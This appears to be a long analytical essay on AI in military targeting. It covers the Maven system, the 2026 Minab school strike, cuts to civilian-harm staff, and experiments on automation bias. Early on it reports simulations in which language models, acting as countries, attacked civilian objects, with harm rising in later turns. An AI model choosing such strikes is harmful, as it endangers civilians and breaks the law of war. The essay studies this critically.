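The systems in Gaza reportedly produced names, buildings and alerts. A language model can also write the summary an officer reads and the plans she chooses from. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects of this kind. Anthropic's model Claude was available on a classified network for summarising intelligence. Scale AI adapted one of Meta's Llama models to propose courses of action. Thunderforge, a prototype from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operational plans and orders and run them in simulated war games.

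Suppose five reports mention the lorry at the barn. Four describe the long tubes, and the fifth records that the farm bought irrigation pipe last week. A model that condenses the reports into three sentences may keep the details most of them share and leave out the pipe purchase. Every sentence of the summary would be true, so the officer could discover the omission only by opening the reports, which the summary is meant to save her from doing. If the model then lists three ways to strike the lorry, she may never consider sending a patrol to look.

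Drinkall tested what models choose when they make military decisions themselves. He ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which models acted as countries over several turns. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, and Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. He counted how often they struck civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. He also gave their actions a simulated civilian death toll, adapted from the limits on expected civilian deaths that commanders such as Gersten used.

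All three models attacked civilian objects in simulations, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average simulated death toll was 28.4 for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the simulations, the average toll rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that seemed cautious in a single-question test might therefore give more destructive advice late in a crisis.

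The experiment doesn't measure how often such advice would lead to an unlawful strike, because no officer reviewed it before the simulated attacks. Drinkall compared the models only with one another, so the results don't show whether human planners would have done better. He used the public versions and says he isn't trying to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Companies have since released several newer generations, which may be more or less careful.

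The differences between models tested on the same crises are harder to dismiss. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An official who buys a model for a headquarters is therefore making much the same kind of choice as the person who sets a threshold, but may not realise it if the contract covers only speed and price. The officer who later reads the model's three options cannot know that a different model would have given her different ones.

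## What happened to human checking as targeting sped up in the 2026 Iran war?

To check the options a model gives her, an officer needs enough time and something to check them against. By most accounts, American staff were short of both when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the Maven Smart System to choose targets, and officials disagree about how much the software contributed to the mistake.

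### From a dot on a map to a strike

The Maven Smart System is decision support software from the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the test did not go especially well. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system during the war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

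*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the system takes in data from many kinds of sensor, including commercial and military satellites, runs computer vision on the images, and shows targets and friendly forces on one map. It also stores assessments of the damage from earlier strikes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, compares it to "Google Earth for war". The user sees white dots, each with details such as its coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

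Suppose a satellite photographs the lorry beside its barn. Maven highlights the image, and an analyst decides whether the lorry is worth pursuing. If it is, staff work out its position, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against other targets and pick a unit to fire. The request to fire then goes up the chain of command through Maven. Once someone with authority approves it, the unit gets the order and fires, and analysts later record the damage. Without Maven, Probasco says, staff have to collect the data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand, with many chances for error.

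A target can also come from an existing list. The Minab school was on the target list because of an old entry. An analyst who confirms a new detection has just looked at the object, but one who accepts an old entry may be relying on someone else's conclusion from years ago. If new detections and old entries appear as the same kind of dot, the person approving the strike has to open the record to find out how old the information is.

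Anthropic's language model Claude was also part of the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same output, because a list of points of interest becomes a list of suggested targets if officers accept most of it. Neither account says that Claude proposed the school.

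Critics have also questioned Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent of objects, while Maven identified about 60 per cent, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and they measure how well software recognises objects in pictures. The military's records listed the building at Minab as part of a military site, so software that recognised every object correctly could still have passed on the wrong label.

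### What did the 20-person team prove?

Probasco's paper traces the comparison between 20 people using Maven and 2,000 people in 2003 to Scarlet Dragon, the exercises through which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven. The exercises began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps's small team matched the "performance" of the 2003 targeting cell, which had a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

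General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison also measures efficiency, and it doesn't include the share of targets that turned out to be what the staff thought they were. Practice targets would be a poor way to measure that, because whoever sets up a firing range knows what every target is, and the targets don't change use the way a building does when it becomes a school. The 2003 cell also specialised in time-critical targets, which may soon be gone, so the comparison doesn't show how many people it takes to recheck a long list of buildings.

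In one encouraging result from the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm worked less well when the weather changed, and they got the developers to improve it. A small team can therefore stay alert to its software's weaknesses, at least when the developers are close by and the results visibly get worse. Soldiers would get no such warning from an old record, because it looks the same after it has become wrong.

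Maven may also have removed some checking that staff did without thinking of it as checking. A clerk copying coordinates from one system to another might notice that they fall on a playground. We don't know how many mistakes staff used to catch this way, so we can't say how many more a headquarters misses when software does the copying.

### How the school stayed on the list

The most detailed account of the Minab school strike is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke anonymously. Hindustan Times, NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* all rely on it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

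The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. For years, the US military had classified the compound as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to NDTV's summary, commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

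In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder identifies that database as MIDB, a system built in the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

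The repeated reviews added little if every reviewer used the same old material. NDTV cites a June report in The New York Times that the officials choosing targets used seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because the walls had already been up for about two years seven years before the strike. The officials may have used pictures older than reported, in which case they lacked the information they needed. Or the school may have been in the pictures without anyone recognising it, in which case they needed more time or more care, and newer pictures might not have helped.

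The Trump administration then ordered an overwhelming air assault. Officials told Bloomberg that the urgency of the order left less time to finalise targets. They also said some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

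Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview about a Drop Site News investigation, reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. NDTV reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. ProPublica, citing Iranian health officials, reports more than 165, Klare's article reports over 170, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports about 180.

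President Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. A preliminary Pentagon investigation later determined that the United States was responsible. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, Admiral Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. He may be right that Iran was still using the neighbouring base, which American forces attacked at about the same time, but the missiles that hit the school don't seem to have been aimed at the base. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes.

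### The people who used to look for schools

American commands had specialists whose job included catching this kind of mistake. Michigan Public (2026) explains that civilian-harm teams planned strikes with commanders, checked that targets were military sites, and helped draw up "no-strike" lists that included schools. They also told planners where many civilians lived and suggested smaller weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90 per cent. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, according to a ProPublica report that Asia Times republished, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

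The Pentagon also had a central office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Intercept (2026) reports that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told the outlet that the Pentagon prevents the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the Pentagon's wider programme for reducing civilian harm, set out in a 2022 plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the Pentagon had already begun dismantling the programme. They stopped paying for a civilian-harm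 data platform that was due to start operating in October 2025, stopped holding steering-committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

As a result, the inspector general found, the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security says the evaluation shows that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the Pentagon needed one. That recommendation and another, to the Joint Staff, were still unresolved when the evaluation was published.

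The cuts removed people who might have found the school, but the inspector general's evaluation can't show that they would have. It began in late 2024, more than a year before the war, to assess how well the Pentagon was carrying out its plan. It also found that, before the cuts, fifteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Still, a full team at Centcom would not have needed secret intelligence to find the school, which Drop Site News says had operated publicly for more than a decade.

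### How long can someone look at each target?

A long target list can leave a staff little time for each target. If 20 people work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they have 240 person-hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. Giving each target an hour would take 1,000 person-hours, or about 84 people working 12 hours.

The figure of 20 people comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps and is an illustration, because the public accounts don't report how many people checked the Iranian targets or how long they worked. The result also depends heavily on when the checking starts, as the table shows.

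| Illustrative staffing for 1,000 targets | Person-hours | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 20 people, one 12-hour day | 240 | 14.4 minutes |
| 84 people, one 12-hour day | 1,008 | about 1 hour |
| 20 people, five 12-hour days | 1,200 | 72 minutes |
| 20 people, thirty 12-hour days | 7,200 | 7.2 hours |

The one-day figures are too pessimistic for this war, because staff had prepared many of the targets before it began. The Minab compound had been on file for years. But targets prepared years earlier still need a check shortly before the attack, and a shorter timetable may leave too little time for it.

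The late check could have been quick. If an analyst needs five minutes to compare a recent picture with the record, 1,000 targets take about 83 person-hours, or a little over four hours for 20 people. Five minutes might well be enough to notice a painted playground. An analyst with only an old picture might not find the school even in a week, so more time helps only if staff also have current information.

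A headquarters doesn't have to give every target the same time either. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to civilians. The 20 people could spend an hour on each of those and still have more than nine minutes for each of the rest. They would need to know which targets are risky, and the age of the newest picture in each file would be a good first guide.

Army leaders hope to go much faster. Probasco reports that they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split the work evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. More people would presumably share the work, but it would take 240 people to allow 14.4 minutes for each decision.

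A longer target list also leads to more mistakes unless the checking improves. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration has said that American forces struck 11,000 targets in Iran. If one target in 500 were wrong and passed every check, 1,000 strikes would include two mistakes and 11,000 would include 22.

### Old data, poor checking or haste?

Some officials told The New York Times in March that the error behind the strike was unlikely to have been caused by new technology and was probably a common human mistake in war. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Their account of where the mistake began is convincing, because the record was out of date by 2017, three years before the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System. In the mid-2010s, American target data on Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years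 old, according to The Decoder. Large staffs had also made terrible mistakes before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

The record was wrong because its data was old. Bloomberg reported that staff expected Maven to flag dated intelligence, which may explain why nobody corrected the record before the missile strike. If the report is right, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

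The lack of a warning is reassuring only to the extent that the software checks for the relevant problem. Suppose one entry in 100 is out of date, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and never flags a current one. An entry without a flag then has only about one chance in 1,000 of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for age at all, the chance is still one in 100, about ten times what someone who wrongly believed in the check would assume.

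Palantir's denial is compatible with this explanation. The company says finding deficiencies in the intelligence wasn't its responsibility, while some of the staff reportedly thought its software was doing that. Both may be sincere, in which case each side left the check to the other. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools after the strike to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. This suggests that Maven did less of this before the strike, or none, but it doesn't suggest that Palantir had promised to do it.

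The evidence of over-reliance is still fairly thin. It comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and some of them may prefer to blame software rather than colleagues. The published accounts don't report how many people relied on Maven in this way, or whether they would have opened a newer picture without it.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more automation, such as automatically checking each target against public services like Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. That might have worked for the school, which operated openly. But staff would still have to know what the new check covers, or they could make the same mistake about a clinic that no public map shows.

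Commanders also chose how fast to go. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the school strike. If they are right, the officials knew about the weakness and accepted the risk. American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether Centcom used this step. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

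Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, the military was short of people skilled at checking targets long before Hegseth's cuts.

A commander could defend the tempo by arguing that a large first attack may destroy missiles before Iran can launch or hide them, and that each hour spent checking might lead to deaths elsewhere. This is a good argument for hitting a mobile launcher at once, but a weaker one for hitting a building that had been on file for years. Centcom could have struck recently verified targets first and left the Minab compound until somebody had looked at a new picture. Waiting might have been dangerous if the base held cruise missiles,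 as Cooper's testimony implies, but Centcom could have attacked the base without attacking the building on the other side of the wall.

Haste seems the most useful of the three explanations because it helps account for the other failures. Staff with little time are less likely to replace old information and more likely to hope that software has done it for them. Maven probably made it practical for Centcom's existing staff to work at that pace, but people chose the pace and could have chosen a slower one with the same software.

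Cooper's statement that humans always make the final decision may be true of this strike too. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Whoever approved the strike could presumably have stopped it. But if that person saw only the old classification, they didn't know they were deciding whether to attack a school.

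### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. Investigators can find out which pictures the staff opened, what Maven showed them, whether anyone requested vetting, and who received the warnings. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had not released it, although officials said it had been almost complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, but the date was not final.

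More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers about civilian casualties in Iran. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days could not start until the investigation was finished, and a Pentagon official said in October that it was still going on. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release, and negotiators were still working on a common text.

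## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

The Pentagon's inquiry could show how one headquarters used its software before one strike, but not what the same staff would have done with different advice. Experiments can test this, because researchers control the advice and know whether it is right. Three recent studies tested military decisions this way, and none found that soldiers approved whatever a machine proposed. Those results are hard to reconcile with the reports from Gaza and Iran, so it matters exactly what the researchers measured.

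### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants checked a pictured aircraft's features against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right.

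Ten test rounds followed. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Participants were told either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still going on. The advice was randomly right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

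Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the advice's influence because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Suppose a participant's first answer is right with probability a. Right advice contradicts that answer with probability 1 − a, and wrong advice contradicts it with probability a. If half the advice is right, the adviser disagrees with the participant half the time, however skilled the participant is. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

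Horowitz and Kahn studied how trust in machine advice varied with people's background in AI. They gave each person a single score based on a short quiz and questions about how much they had heard or read about AI and their experience of programming and using AI applications. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who knew a little to be overconfident, and those who knew a lot to recognise when to check its advice. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it.

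The results followed that pattern. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer. The chance rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, it rose from 19 per cent to 29, then fell to 22.

However, changing an answer isn't the same as automation bias, because about half of the advice was right. The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but they might have relied on it at the right moments. The study's appendix has better evidence, from people who got fewer than three practice rounds right. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that mattered turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background.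 Knowing more about AI seems to have helped these people choose when to listen to it.

It's less clear how much knowledge is enough. In the study's statistical model, a background score of x, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289x − 1.547x². This effect peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. According to the model, a little more knowledge would have made most of them more reliant on the AI. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score of 0.22. An army therefore can't assume that a one-day introduction to AI will make its officers more careful. Background is also a poor predictor of whether any one person will switch, since the study's models account for only about 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in who switched.

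People also changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. They may have assumed that an unfinished program would still do better than a person who wasn't fully trained.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a few bonus points. They compared the cadets' answers with those given in 2022 by the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

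The aircraft differed in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. In the first five test rounds, participants could see enough to confirm the answer from the guide. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden, so even a closer look might not have been enough to identify the aircraft.

The study reports that cadets switched answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds and civilians in 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it didn't, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered to the cadets. This is close to what calibrated trust requires, because they responded to evidence of reliability rather than to the kind of adviser. But that evidence was worthless in this experiment, because the "extensively tested" adviser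 was wrong just as often as the other one.

The same study's descriptive tables give much higher switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, so they may count only switches towards wrong advice, or only those towards right advice, but this is a guess. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets, but it's unclear which set shows how often participants changed their minds.

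Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes using only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. They classified following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. Rejecting wrong advice and following right advice both counted as correct. The table gives their counts. The rows marked "estimated" assume that the AI was wrong in half of these rounds.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
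|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Coded as automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice that people followed | 18% | 8% |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated share of right advice coded as rejected | 90% | 89% |

The published error rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent look small partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A separate analysis in the study covered only wrong advice, which participants could have recognised as mistaken. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 per cent for civilians, about twice the cadets' 8.3 per cent. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 rounds, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

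The figures for aversion are much harder to believe. Taken at face value, they mean that both groups rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations. More probably, many participants identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer, which the study then counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, about twice the number that should have involved a disagreement. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups therefore has little support. They caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

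### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, since it covers both AI and high-stakes decisions, but they say they can't prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, saying that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical". But the experiment didn't train anybody or compare cadets who had taken an AI course with those who hadn't.

Cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely more than they would have got by tossing a coin. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Suppose a participant believes the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. With a the participant's own accuracy and r the adviser's, and assuming their errors are unrelated, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree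 is:

r(1 − a) ÷ [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

For a civilian with 52 per cent accuracy, this is about 68 per cent, so switching makes sense. For a cadet with 77 per cent accuracy, it is about 41 per cent, so the cadet should keep the first answer. In general, switching makes sense only if r is greater than a. Two equally sensible people could therefore behave differently, and the study would code more of the civilian's decisions as automation bias.

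The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of skill. The same analysis also counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, because after adjustment for group, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

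The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians lived in nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. Kahn and colleagues are less worried about the three-year gap between the surveys, because recognising a wing tip doesn't depend on current technology. That is true of the task, but people who had spent those years using chatbots may have learned to expect mistakes that are stated confidently.

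The cadets' opinions suggest something like that. They were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians and more likely to see many beneficial uses for it, but they were also more doubtful of its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed were ahead by about 27 points.

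### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to the systems used in Gaza. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler replicated the interface and functions of a decision support system that armed forces use for targeting, then tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

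*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants assessed possible strikes using intelligence from either software or people. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

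The finding shows that participants trusted the software less than they trusted people. That would be too little trust only if the software was at least as reliable. Participants could also have trusted the software less and still not been careful enough. Suppose 70 per cent of them approve a bad recommendation when it comes from an analyst, and 60 per cent approve it when it comes from software. The comparison would show algorithm aversion, yet most of the people using the software would have approved a strike they should have stopped. Shereshevsky's essay doesn't give the approval rates.

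People may also have a good reason to become more cautious about software as the expected harm to civilians rises. In the earlier calculation about the lorry, the officer had to be more than 80 per cent sure at one level of harm and more than 90 per cent sure at a higher one. If an officer believes that analysts are right 92 per cent of the time and software 85 per cent, the officer would approve a strike on the advice of either at the lower level of harm, but only on the analysts' advice at the higher level. A modest difference in how reliable people believe each source to be could therefore produce the pattern in the experiment, even if they have no special dislike of machines.

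Other work has found that soldiers prefer to rely on people when more is at stake. According to a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed the finding. It was also based on what soldiers said they preferred, whereas the Israeli participants had to approve or reject a simulated strike.

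In the second Israeli experiment, participants received more detail about the basis for a recommendation, and the gap between how they treated advice from software and advice from people disappeared. A commenter on Schneier on Security who read the article says the scenarios showed three points of source data. According to the abstract, such explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice.

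Explanations could help officers catch mistakes. If the software lists its reasons for choosing a man as a changed phone, a house move and a messaging group shared with a militant, an officer may realise that the first two are true of nearly every displaced family. A score of 83 wouldn't prompt that thought. But an explanation that includes only the evidence in favour of a strike may persuade the officer without revealing what the software left out. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged people to check the output independently. An explanation that increases trust is therefore an improvement only if it also helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

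The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, two officers could see the same screen and explanation but decide differently for reasons unrelated to the software.

### How much do the experiments resemble a targeting cell?

In all three studies, a wrong answer harmed no one. That might have made participants careless, and so more willing to accept the machine's advice. It might also have made refusing easier, since their caution could not let a rocket hit a camp, and no superior was demanding more targets. Another reader on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

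The participants also had little time to form habits. The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, while an officer in a targeting cell may handle dozens of recommendations a day for weeks. Cadets are also young, still in training and have a strong incentive to learn to use these tools well. Experienced targeting staff have more skill, but perhaps also more confidence in a system that has served them well. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the armed forces.

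The aircraft experiments also differ from a targeting cell in the order of events. In the experiments, people looked at the wings and gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgment to defend. The survey also reminded them of that answer before they made their final choice. In a targeting cell, the recommendation usually comes first, and an officer may never form a separate opinion about whether a building is a barracks. This probably makes it easier to go along with the software than it was in the experiments.

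The advice was also wrong about half the time, which is more often than any army would accept if it had a choice. Even Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time in the army's own reported check. A participant who looked carefully at the wings would have noticed about two mistakes in the first five test rounds. Participants therefore had good reason to become suspicious quickly, and the low rates of automation bias may not apply to software that has been right for months.

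### Why accurate systems can produce more automation bias

Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely, even though more accurate software gives people fewer mistakes to follow. They draw on research in other fields, citing a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That comparison concerns steadiness as well as accuracy, because seeing a system get worse from time to time reminds people to check it.

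Some of the effect occurs even when people act sensibly. Suppose a cadet identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and can't tell which identifications are doubtful. By the rule above, the cadet should ignore an adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time and always follow one that is right 95 per cent of the time. The cadet then follows all of the stronger adviser's mistakes and none of the weaker one's, but is right 95 per cent of the time with the stronger adviser and 77 per cent with the weaker one. Someone who counted only the mistakes the cadet followed would conclude that the stronger adviser had made the cadet more biased.

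Trust in machine advice becomes bias in the full sense when people stop looking at evidence that would have shown them which advice was wrong. They stop gradually, because checking takes effort and seldom finds a mistake when the system is accurate. An officer who handles 50 recommendations a day will see about five mistakes a day if one in ten is wrong. If only one in 500 is wrong, the officer will see about one mistake every ten working days, after checking several hundred good recommendations. Patriot crews who sat through uneventful shifts had the same problem.

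Whether more accurate software leads to fewer mistakes depends on how quickly people's checking gets worse as the software improves. The number of mistakes that get through is the number of recommendations times the software's error rate times the share of errors that people miss. The figures below are invented.

| Recommendations | Share that are wrong | Share of errors people catch | Mistakes that get through |
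|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 30% | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 90 |

In the second row, a small improvement in the software does harm because people relax more than the improvement justifies. In the third, the software is so much better that poor checking matters less. Armies therefore have no reason to prefer inaccurate software, but they can't assume people will keep catching the same share of mistakes after an upgrade. The last row is more worrying in practice because a headquarters that trusts its software may use it to produce many more targets.

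None of the three experiments could show this process. In the aircraft studies, everyone received equally unreliable advice, even when the screen mentioned "extensive testing", and participants had at most ten rounds to become complacent. To show the process, researchers would have to vary the quality of advice between groups and follow them for much longer.

### Can reluctant officers approve thousands of targets?

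The Israeli experiments found people reluctant to rely on software, while Israeli officers told journalists that they had approved some of Lavender's names after a 20-second check. Both could be true, because participants in the experiments were free to approve or refuse, whereas the officers in Gaza said the army had decided to accept the software's margin of error for junior militants. An officer who distrusted Lavender could still have approved its names because the policy required little more than that brief check.

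Kahn and colleagues take a similar view. They say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were prepared to accept. The first claim goes further than the evidence, because an officer said he made 20-second checks himself, though he didn't describe them as the whole approval process. The second fits what the officers said. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following the army's procedures, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased individual. Experiments that test one person at a time can't detect this kind of fault.

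Officers can be more sceptical of targets suggested by software and still approve many more attacks, because the software can suggest so many more targets. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that might find 100 targets a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the targets that analysts find but only half of those from the software. They would approve 90 strikes a year with the traditional process and 9,125 with the software. Shereshevsky considers this growth in scale a more profound risk than automation bias, though he says his argument about scale is theoretical, not an experimental result. He also leaves open whether an army set on widespread destruction would be much more restrained without the software.

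### What happens when the machine gives no warning?

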